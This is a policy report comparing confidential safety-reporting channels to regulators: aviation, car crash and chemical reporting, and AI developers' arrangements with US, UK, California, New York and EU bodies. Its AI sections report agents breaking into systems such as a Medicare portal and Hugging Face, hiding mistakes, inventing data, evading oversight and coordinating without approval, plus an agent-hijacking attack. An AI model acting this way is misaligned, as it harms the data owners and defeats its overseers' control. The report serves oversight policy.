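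It is less clear which part of the arrangement worked. NASA replaced the FAA as the recipient of reports, and AOPA credits the FAA's deputy administrator, James Dow, with insisting on strong immunity incentives despite a "significant bureaucratic battle". The FAA's own programme may already have offered some leniency, since NASA's list of documents governing immunity and confidentiality includes a Federal Register notice from 1975. If it did, the change of recipient probably mattered a great deal. The EPA's waiver of penalties for old chemical studies brought in 11,000 of them, which is separate evidence for the value of use protection. No agency varied secrecy and immunity independently in either case, so nobody can say how many reports each would have produced alone.

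The ASRS waiver also protects individuals, who could lose their livelihoods if they lost their licences. A waiver of government penalties would do less for a company, which could still lose sales or be sued.

Later growth is weaker evidence, because reporters were protected throughout. NASA received 8,841 reports a month in 2023, about 22 times the early rate, but people can now file online, and airlines pass on reports from their ASAP schemes electronically. The number of reports also depends on traffic. Reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, so the drop doesn't show that the average flight became safer.

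The standard statistical objection to ASRS is that its reports can show that a hazard exists, as they did with the charts, but not how common it is. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article, warns that people often treat the data as statistically valid when "this is demonstrably not the case". An airport that generates four times as many reports as another may be more dangerous, but it may also be busier or have pilots who are more conscientious about filing. The waiver probably skews the sample further, because pilots have most reason to report mistakes that the FAA could discover anyway.

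### NHTSA's compulsory crash reports

NHTSA began requiring crash reports in June 2021 through an order to named companies. The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). It distinguishes Level 2 driver assistance, which can steer and control speed while a human driver constantly supervises, from automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions. A crash on a public road may have to be reported if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

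| Most serious result of the crash | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Property damage of more than $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
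| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, after another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

The deadlines start when the company has notice of the crash. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

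NHTSA decided in advance that companies may claim only three answers in a crash report as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. For the other answers, NHTSA said it was "providing no assurance" of confidentiality. It cited *Argus Leader*, in which the Supreme Court left open whether information needs such an assurance to count as confidential.

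To claim confidentiality for an answer under 49 CFR Part 512, the company ticks a box beside it. In the narrative, it must also bracket the specific words it considers secret. It then emails NHTSA's lawyers a letter of justification, a certificate, and two software-generated copies of the report, one full and one redacted. NHTSA's 2026 notice on automated driving also includes instructions for submitting confidential comments, so the agency accepts confidential evidence in a public docket as well as in crash reports.

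### Tesla's redactions

Nearly all the redacted narratives in driver-assistance crash reports come from Tesla. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, last updated in October 2026 by the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, found that Tesla had filed about 85% of the industry's Level 2 (driver-assistance) reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, and had chosen to redact the narrative in 99.9% of them. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none. Electrek wants Tesla to stop redacting the narratives, but anyone can check its counts against the files that NHTSA publishes.

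NHTSA's staff can read the full narratives, but crash victims' families, independent researchers and state officials do not have access to them. NHTSA says it cannot give confidential information to state governments. Under the 2016 chemicals law, by contrast, states can get confidential data if they agree to protect it.

Electrek has recovered part of the record by comparing the unredacted answers, such as the city, vehicle, time and speed, with local news reports. By October it had matched nine fatal crashes. In Lake Mary, Florida, and Mesa, Arizona, other vehicles ran into Teslas that had stopped in a live traffic lane, and the federal reports listed driver assistance as engaged. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that Tesla redacted the reasons. The visible answers don't prove that the software stopped the cars, because "engaged"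 can mean that it was on shortly before the crash, or even that the driver had tried to turn it on. A company could explain in the narrative which of these happened.

Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told Congress in 2023 that the redactions "may not be limited to information that is confidential business information", according to Torque News' *Tesla's 18 ADS Crash Reports All Contain Same 47 Words*. Consumer Reports (2026) accepted that some technical details deserve protection but told NHTSA that companies should rarely, if ever, be able to treat details of public-road crashes as confidential.

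Tesla says disclosure would harm it financially, according to Electrek. Its rivals' openness suggests that a carmaker can publish narratives and stay in business, but this may not defeat Tesla's legal claim, since the *Argus Leader* test depends on how Tesla treats its own information. Tesla's own disclosures could weaken the claim more. Electrek notes that after a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, details came out that let Tesla point to the driver overriding the system.

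Tesla also reversed course on its robotaxis in 2026, when it released all 17 crash narratives, as Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* describes. It had been the only operator of automated driving systems to redact every narrative. Most of the crashes were not the automated system's fault, though Electrek found some of them concerning. Tesla had therefore been withholding much information that helped its case, which counts against the theory that companies withhold mainly bad news.

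### Changes in 2025 and since

The 2025 version of the order, in force since June 16 of that year, reduced what companies must file. NHTSA dropped a one-day deadline for some reports, introduced the $1,000 threshold for minor crashes of automated cars, and stopped requiring monthly reports from companies that had no crashes. Usually only one company now has to report each crash. The order kept the three confidential fields. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), Consumer Reports welcomed the programme's survival but said the changes did little about underreporting.

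In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's reporting (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Tesla answered the agency's questions in November and asked it to keep the marked parts of the answers secret (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025). Outsiders may therefore be unable to fully check Tesla's explanation of its reporting.

In March 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on renewing the programme and received 14, four of them from one person. In May it announced in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it would keep the order as it was and planned to turn it into a regulation. It expected about 110 companies to make 9,574 filings a year, including updates. It said it would keep reviewing what companies had marked as confidential to see whether it could release more, but did not say how many confidentiality claims it had rejected.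 Its monthly data files leave out anything a company claims is confidential business information, so, as with chemicals, even a weak claim keeps information out of the files until officials challenge it.

### What each system misses

NASA relies on people to report voluntarily, and it publishes a selection of their reports without names. NHTSA can compel companies to report, so its disputes are over what the public may see and what a company must know before it has to report.

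Consumer Reports wanted any company technically able to monitor its cars to have a duty to find and report crashes. It cited two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of the one in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of the one in Philadelphia a month later, when federal investigators contacted the company. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the data collection to detect crashes for NHTSA. NHTSA replied that its definition of notice already covered information from any source, which is true, but the definition does not require companies to look for crashes.

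The two systems also collect almost opposite kinds of event. ASRS is for mistakes and near misses, and its waiver excludes accidents. NHTSA requires reports of crashes, and in 2026 it declined to add near misses or cases where the automation successfully intervened, because of the burden on industry. A system like NHTSA's would not have received reports about the Gipper charts until two aircraft collided. Reports of near misses are also harder to compel, since often only the people involved know that anything happened. Automated cars may be an exception because they record a great deal about each journey.

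Mandatory reporting has not produced crash rates either. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) points out that the order does not require companies to report how far their systems drive, so researchers cannot calculate rates from NHTSA's data. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) objects for the same reason to using crash counts to compare risk. Suppose one company reports 85 crashes in 100 million miles and another reports 15 in 10 million. The first has 85% of the crashes but a lower rate, 0.85 per million miles compared with 1.5. Even these rates might not be comparable, because one company might drive mostly on motorways and the other in cities.

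NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism rather than a scorecard, and says it can ask for mileage when it investigates. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, the proposed SELF DRIVE Act would replace the order with a national repository of serious crashes involving automated driving systems, which state and local transport agencies could use. Every quarter for at least five years, manufacturers would also have to report the total miles driven with those systems.

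## Confidential channels between AI developers and governments

AI developers give governments some safety evidence in private. Several let officials test their models before release, and laws in California and the European Union require certain reports. A test result missing from a public docket may therefore be in a government file, though often in an office that was not involved in the docket.

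| Channel | Who takes part | What they provide | Who receives it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, by choice | Access to models | CAISI and testers from other agencies | Active |
| UK testing agreements | Several large labs, by choice | Access to models | UK AI Security Institute | Active |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers of models with advanced cyber abilities, by choice | Up to 30 days' early access | Federal agencies, including the NSA | Framework still unpublished in September |
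| Commerce's 2024 proposal | Companies training the largest models, by law | Quarterly notices and answers to questions | Bureau of Industry and Security | Apparently never made final |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, by law | Incident reports and risk summaries | Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, by law | Incident reports | Department of Financial Services | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 |
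| EU AI Act | Makers of the most capable models, by law, with details in a voluntary code | Incident and model reports | EU AI Office | In force |
| White House Accord | Six companies, by choice | Nothing directly | Company boards | Auditors due by December 31 |

### Testing agreements in the United States and Britain

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the office now called CAISI test their models. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. On May 5, 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

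Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with weakened or no safeguards so testers can see what the model can do. This access lets officials choose their own tests instead of relying on the ones a commenter describes. But officials see only the models developers offer them, and NIST does not mention any duty for developers to hand over their own test results or incident records.

In September 2025, OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in its ChatGPT agent. An attacker who combined them with agent hijacking could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI therefore already knew how often this attack on a commercial agent succeeded when it asked the public about agent security in January 2026.

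NIST's announcement does not give the confidentiality terms, but Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act would normally protect private material that a company shares under a promise of secrecy. CAISI does not license models or write binding rules, so its findings mostly lead to product fixes and voluntary guidance. Under *Portland Cement*, a regulator would probably have to publish the critical data before basing a binding rule on those findings.

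Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, also tests models by agreement and has no power to block a release. According to the newsletter Superintelligence, Microsoft signed agreements with the institute and CAISI on the same day, and the British one was deliberately broader. UK freedom of information law exempts information that a public body received in confidence, if releasing it would give the supplier grounds to sue. The British and American institutes have sometimes published their findings. In late 2024, they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, then released reports on both.

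President Trump added another voluntary channel on June 2, 2026, when he signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026). He told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design a framework under which developers could give the government early access to "covered frontier models". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. A developer can provide access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners, under terms on confidentiality, intellectual property and use. Depending on how agencies write them, the terms on use could keep officials from relying on what they learn when making rules. The order also rules out using this part to create a compulsory licence for new models.

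The government had not published the framework by September 9, when 28 organisations asked the president to release it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), groups as different as Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity accepted that parts might need to stay secret, but objected to hiding the standards and structure of the process. An agency can publish how it tests models without publishing any company's results, so protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to withhold the whole framework.

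### The reports Commerce proposed to require

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, proposed making some reports compulsory under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries important to national defence. Any US company training a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or planning to within six months, would have had to notify BIS every quarter, as would owners of very large computing clusters. BIS would then have sent questions about red-teaming results, security measures and who held the model's weights, and companies would have had 30 days to answer.

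The Act's secrecy rule is stronger than Exemption 4. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish its answers unless the president finds that withholding them is against the interest of national defence. BIS could still have used the answers to decide where new rules were needed, but could not easily have cited them in public.

BIS usually lets people commenting on a proposed rule file a version marked "business confidential" along with a public one, and its AI notice appears to have done the same. If so, BIS accepted confidential comments on AI policy in the same year that NTIA, which is also part of the Commerce Department, told commenters to leave confidential material out.

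BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. The law firm Linklaters notes that the reporting requirements behind the BIS proposal ended when Executive Order 14110 was revoked.

### State laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it has extra requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. It created three confidential routes to government:

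- **Incidents.** Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.
- **Internal use.** Large developers must send the same office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models inside the company. They do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.
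- **Employees.** Staff responsible for managing these risks can report serious dangers to the state attorney general or a federal authority, and employers may not retaliate.

California exempts all three from its public-records law, so a report stays secret even if it has no commercial value. Exemption 4 would not guarantee that. But the law does not generally bar officials from using an incident report against the company that filed it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The protection for employees covers only reports to government and to certain people inside the company. It would not clearly cover contact with a private evaluator such as METR, which is the kind of contact at issue in the dispute over Tomek Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI.

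California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The last three grounds can cover information hazards. A company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The full version stays with the company, which must keep it for five years, whereas the FDA's two-copy system gives the agency the full version.

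The Office of Emergency Services can pass reports to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies. From January 2027, it must also publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year. These summaries could help legislators decide whether to change the law, but the office has no general power to set safety standards for AI.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows California's law closely but gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. The reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which appears to have some power to write regulations, so the officials who receive the reports may also be able to act on them. Congress could still intervene, and a bipartisan draft bill in June 2026 would have temporarily overridden some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

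### The European Union's AI Office

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed its safety chapter, but Meta declined. Companies that sign the chapter also send the AI Office a model report, normally before they put a model on the EU market.

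A model report describes how the developer tested for severe risks, which safeguards it added and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes available reports from outside evaluators. It is closer to a drug application than anything in US federal AI policy, because a regulator gets the developer's reasoning and evidence together. But the developer still designs most of the tests and does not have to register each one in advance, as a drug company does with its trials.

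Article 78 of the Act requires officials and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, confidential business information and intellectual property. They may ask only for data that is strictly necessary for their work, must keep it secure, and must delete it when they no longer need it for that work. The code lets companies remove sensitive details from any summary they publish.

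The AI Office supervises developers and helps prepare the Commission's guidance and codes. Its officials can therefore apply lessons from confidential reports when they revise the rules, even if they can't quote the reports. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2, 2026, which gives them more reason to file complete reports.

### Auditors who report to company boards

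On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

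Under the terms quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the auditors report to the board committee. The quoted terms do not require anyone to send the findings to the government or publish them. If an auditor found that a lab's monitoring missed half of its agents' unauthorised actions, federal officials might never hear of it.

In December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that no deadline applies to the audits themselves. The accord may still matter for government evidence, because an audit creates a record that Congress or a regulator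 could later demand.

### OpenAI's 19 published cases

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. These cases are a useful test of these channels because they include the kind of operating failures that companies left out of the NIST docket.

OpenAI published six of the cases on September 16. They happened during training or evaluation and included attempts to hide mistakes, invent data and act without permission, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The company promised to disclose such behaviour more systematically, including attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that OpenAI was introducing a new process for reporting safety problems internally.

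Four more incidents followed on October 16, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

These disclosures show that a company can describe serious failures in public without revealing its training methods. They are weaker evidence of what companies would normally disclose, because OpenAI was already under pressure over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. They also do not show how many cases OpenAI left out.

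California's SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law reserves that term for dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some of OpenAI's cases of evasion might come close, but the developer is the first to judge whether they qualify.

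In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state has also sued the company over the attack. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance on its first page. The state alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed warning signs in the preceding weeks. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only days later, when Hugging Face told it. A duty to report would have achieved little during those days because OpenAI did not know there was anything to report.

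### The Medicare portal

The Australian government learned of another breach almost three months after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

Early on June 19, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or login details.

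OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On September 10, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

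| Stage | Dates | Days | Share of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before OpenAI documented the breach | June 19 to August 12 | 54 | 59% |
| Before OpenAI told Services Australia | August 12 to September 10 | 29 | 32% |
| Before the news reached the prime minister's office | September 10 to 19 | 9 | 10% |

OpenAI had a record of the breach by August 12 at the latest, so the first stage may have been a little shorter and the second longer.

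Secrecy can't explain the first stage, since OpenAI could not report something it hadn't noticed. Nor does it explain the third, when the government was slow to notice the email and pass on the news. The email was private, and OpenAI had offered to brief the agency's security staff and provide supporting evidence. If anything, officials worried about too little secrecy, because they feared OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

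That leaves the 29 days in the middle, which OpenAI may have spent checking the facts, taking legal advice or deciding whom to tell. The timeline does not show which. Fear of publicity could have contributed, but a better promise of confidentiality could have affected only about a third of the delay.

Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach. He also complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems may have been compromised.

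None of the channels described here clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia:

- NIST describes the CAISI agreements as covering model testing and research, and does not mention incidents abroad.
- The breach caused no known injury, so it probably did not count as a critical safety incident in California.
- The EU's AI Act generally excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and the portal was not in Europe.
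- New York's law was not yet in force, and the companies had not yet signed the White House Accord.

A broader reporting duty would have helped somewhat. If California's 15-day limit had applied from August 12, OpenAI would have had to report by August 27, two weeks before it sent the email. New York's 72-hour limit would have made the deadline August 15. But the report would have gone to a US state office, which would then have had to alert Australia. Both limits also start only when the company discovers the incident, so neither would have shortened the 54 days before August 12. NHTSA's crash reports have the same weakness.

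Australia's government now plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. In cases like this one, a duty to monitor agents and notify the victim directly would probably help more than a promise to keep reports secret.

### Startups, academics and outside testers

Most of these channels serve a few large companies. A startup that builds agents on another company's model has no testing agreement and has not trained a model large enough for SB 53 to apply. The coalition that wrote to President Trump warned that a framework shared only with the largest developers would disadvantage smaller and open-source labs and might let big companies influence the rules. A startup can still phone or email CAISI, but without the confidentiality terms that a large lab can negotiate.

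Academics have even fewer options. The Princeton team that tested 14 models could publish its findings because they were safe to release. If the team had found a reliable way to make a model give instructions for a nerve agent, it could have told the developer, but the developer might have disputed the finding or done nothing. California's Office of Emergency Services must accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as companies. But a weakness found in a laboratory test would rarely meet the definition, because nobody has been hurt and no model has deceived its developer.

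Outside testers hired by a developer often see more, but their evidence usually reaches officials through the developer. In the EU, their reports go into the developer's model report, and under the White House Accord they go to the developer's board. A tester who thinks the developer has played down a result may be unable to tell the government without breaking a non-disclosure agreement.

### Agencies outside the arrangement

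Not all federal agencies see what CAISI sees. Evaluators from across government may take part in its tests, and CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, to give feedback. The taskforce focuses on national security, so it is a natural place to share results about biological weapons or hacking. Officials who regulate medical devices or set purchasing policy have no similarly obvious way to learn that a model gives unsafe medical advice or misreads instructions in ordinary office work.

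Executive Order 14409 could widen this gap because its benchmarking process is classified. Officials without a security clearance could not read the detailed results, even if their agency were preparing a rule on the same model. The order allows agencies to share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not require them to send the results to other regulators. California's emergency office may forward incident reports to federal agencies but doesn't have to.

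Staff running the dockets at NTIA, OMB and OSTP could ask CAISI what it had learned, but the answer would depend on the terms each developer had negotiated and on whether the staff knew of a relevant test to ask about.

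## What a confidential channel in an AI docket would need

Officials running an AI docket would depend less on other agencies' files if commenters could send them confidential evidence directly. Several existing channels could serve as models, and they protect different information from different people.

| Channel | Who files | What is protected | From whom | Limits on officials' use | Who checks secrecy claims | What the public gets | Evidence of extra disclosure |
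|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA, NIST and OMB dockets | Anyone | Nothing | No one | None | No one; commenters remove their own secrets | The comments | None |
| FDA two-copy comments | Anyone | Passages the commenter blacks out | The public, subject to FOIA | None | FDA, probably only on request | Redacted copy | No published count |
| Drug applications | Companies seeking approval | Trade secrets and much trial data | The public and rivals | None | FDA | Redacted reviews after approval | FDA had trials that journals never published, but filing was compulsory |
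| EPA chemical filings | Chemical companies, by law | Business secrets, but not health effects | The public and rivals, but not states or treating doctors | None | EPA, often late | Whatever is not claimed as secret, if EPA releases it | 11,000 old studies after EPA waived penalties |
| NASA aviation reports | Anyone in aviation | The reporter's identity | Everyone, including the FAA | Little use for enforcement, and some penalties waived | No one; NASA removes all names | Selected reports without names | From none in six months to about 400 a month |
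| NHTSA crash reports | Car and software companies, by law | Three answers | The public and state governments | None | NHTSA | The other answers | Cannot tell; filing is compulsory |
| CAISI testing agreements | Five developers, by choice | Terms not announced | Terms not announced | Terms not announced | Terms not announced | Occasional findings | CAISI found two unknown flaws in ChatGPT agent |
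| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, by law | Whole reports | The public | Few | No one; the law covers every report | Yearly summary from 2027 | None yet |

The clearest evidence of extra disclosure comes from NASA's programme, but no case in the table shows that confidentiality alone brings in more evidence. An agency that opens a confidential channel for AI should therefore publish the number of submissions it receives through that channel.

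### The Administrative Conference's advice

ACUS set out the main options for handling confidential comments in Recommendation 2020-2, adopted in December 2020. Christopher Yoo wrote the report behind it, drawing on interviews and roundtables with officials, a survey of ACUS members, seven major legal mandates and agencies' notices. According to The Regulatory Review, the notices varied widely, and some did not tell commenters whether the agency would screen their comments or publish them automatically. Agencies that withheld material were fairly evenly split between redacting it, combining it with other data and removing names.

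ACUS wants agencies to warn commenters that their comments will generally become public, and to state whether they offer any promise of confidentiality. For agencies that screen comments before posting them, it recommends trying the least secretive option first:

1. Redact the protected passages and publish the rest.
2. If redaction is not feasible, consider publishing a summary.
3. If several similar comments raise the same problem, consider publishing combined figures.
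4. If all of these would still reveal the secret, withhold the whole comment and describe it in as much detail as possible.

Redaction would suit a safety report that presents its failure rates separately from its training methods. A summary would work better for a long conversation in which a model explains a dangerous procedure, since every page may contain dangerous details.

Combined figures are riskier in an industry with few companies. Suppose two labs report how often their safeguards fail, and the agency publishes only the average, 8%. A lab with a 4% rate can work out that its rival's is 12%. ACUS advises agencies to consult data scientists to prevent this. In its rules on business secrets, the EPA also suggests using multi-year averages or asking the company to agree to a partial release.

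ACUS lets each agency decide whether to promise confidentiality, so NIST's refusal to accept confidential material was consistent with the recommendation. For agencies that do promise it, ACUS suggests having commenters mark the confidential text and file two copies. It does not suggest making commenters justify each claim, penalising false claims or setting an expiry date for claims. Judging by the history of chemical regulation, companies will claim confidentiality for too much material without such checks.

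Agencies can be just as vague about their own redactions. In *The Agency Obligation to Explain Redactions*, Foster (2026) argues that agencies routinely give boilerplate reasons for redacting records requested under FOIA, and that courts lack the power to require better explanations at that stage. An AI docket could avoid some of this vagueness by requiring a short public label on each redaction, such as "training method" or "laboratory step". Readers could then see what kind of material was missing, and officials could quickly spot a wrong label, such as "training method" on a failure rate.

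The recommendation does not cover an information hazard with no commercial value, which would need separate protection like Part 193's for aviation safety reports.

### Relying on secret evidence for a binding rule

ACUS did not resolve how an agency could rely on protected material to explain a rule. Two cases since *Portland Cement* show how strictly the D.C. Circuit enforces the duty to publish critical data.

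In *American Radio Relay League, Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008), Judges Rogers, Tatel and Kavanaugh reviewed a rule on sending broadband through power lines, which can interfere with amateur radio. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone, cable and radio services, had relied partly on five staff studies that it released only after issuing the rule, and with parts blacked out. The court sent the rule back to the FCC, though Kavanaugh questioned the legal basis for the disclosure duty.

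The later case concerned cords on window blinds, which can strangle small children. The Consumer Product Safety Commission counted at least 209 deaths and near-strangulations, and used them to estimate that a strict standard for custom-made blinds would bring about $23 million in benefits. In 123 of those incidents, it could not tell whether the blinds were custom-made. Manufacturers got heavily redacted copies of about a third of the incident reports through FOIA. They got a spreadsheet summarising the incidents only after they sued.

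In *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2023), Judge Pan wrote that the agency should have published the reports with sensitive details removed. She doubted that the summaries would have been enough even if the agency had published them on time. The manufacturers had to show only that they would have had something useful to say about the reports, not that seeing them would have changed the rule. The court struck down the rule for this and other reasons.

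Neither case involved a company's trade secrets, which would put an agency in a harder position. The agency would have to publish the evidence before relying on it, but the Trade Secrets Act could forbid publication. The agency could ask the company to release the few figures that matter, or it could use the confidential file as a lead and produce public evidence of its own. Producing that evidence is easiest with an open-weight model, because officials can download it and repeat the test.

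An agency that decides not to regulate can still be faulted in court for relying on undisclosed evidence. A passengers' group petitioned the FAA to set minimum seat sizes, arguing that cramped rows could slow an evacuation. The FAA refused, and withheld evacuation tests with smaller seats because they were aircraft makers' proprietary information, according to BuzzFeed News' *FAA Defends Its Decision Not To Limit How Small Seats Can Be*. Fortune (2017) reports that the court criticised the agency's use of "undisclosed tests using unknown parameters" and concluded that "that type of vaporous record will not do." An AI agency could lose the same way if it rejected a petition for safety rules because of reassuring tests it had not disclosed.

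### Relying on secret evidence after an RFI

After an RFI, an agency can use confidential answers to plan its own tests, write voluntary guidance or advise the president. If it later proposes a rule and the disclosure duty applies, its officials will still remember what they read. An official convinced by a confidential test may be tempted to cite weaker public studies instead, which would mislead readers about the reason for the rule. Before proposing a rule, the agency could list the confidential evidence it is relying on and ask each company to release the critical parts. If a company refused, the agency would have to check whether the public evidence could support the rule on its own.

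Critics have less recourse against secret evidence when there is no rule to challenge. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that courts and the public cannot hold government to account for actions they cannot understand. The FAA's decision to let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again, after two crashes that killed 346 people, is an example from outside rulemaking. The passengers' group from the seating case requested the documents behind the decision under FOIA. The D.C. Circuit upheld the FAA's refusal under Exemption 4, according to Justia's summary of *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. FAA* (2023). Outside engineers therefore could not use those documents to check the FAA's conclusions about the modified aircraft.

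Flyers Rights Education Fund had argued that a company cannot reasonably expect secrecy for documents it hands over after the government explicitly says it will disclose them, according to the Department of Justice's *Flyers Rts. Educ. Fund, Inc. v. FAA* (2023). The argument failed against the FAA, but it would be stronger in a docket like NIST's, where the agency had said it would post comments without redaction. An agency that adds a confidential channel should therefore promise secrecy in the same notice that announces public posting, and say that the posting rule does not apply to material filed through that channel.

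### Letting opponents' lawyers and experts read the file

A protective order lets selected outsiders read confidential filings if they agree not to disclose them or use them for anything other than the proceeding. The FCC adopted a model order in 1998, according to its *Handling Confidential Information* (2023), and has since issued protective orders in dockets for binding rules.

One of those dockets was about the price of phone calls from prison. The FCC's *Rates for Interstate Inmate Calling Services* (2020) offered outside lawyers and consultants a database that included location data FCC staff had added, which others might have struggled to reproduce. Phone companies and their critics could then use the same figures to argue over the proposed price caps. In another rulemaking, the FCC's *Special Access Protective Order Public Notice* said that people needed to analyse the confidential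 data to take part effectively.

The FCC's *Promoting Technological Solutions to Combat Contraband Wireless Device Use in Correctional Facilities* (2023) sets out the procedure in detail. It covers applications to certify systems that detect smuggled phones in prisons, and it protects sensitive law enforcement information as well as business secrets:

1. The company files a full copy under seal and a redacted public copy with the same page numbers.
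2. Anyone who wants to read the full copy signs a pledge and sends it to the company at least five business days in advance.
3. The company has three business days to object. If it does, the reader must wait until the FCC settles the matter.
4. Readers may use the information only in that proceeding and any court case arising directly from it.
5. If the FCC needs to discuss the information in a decision, it can publish a redacted version and give the full one only to a court and the approved readers.

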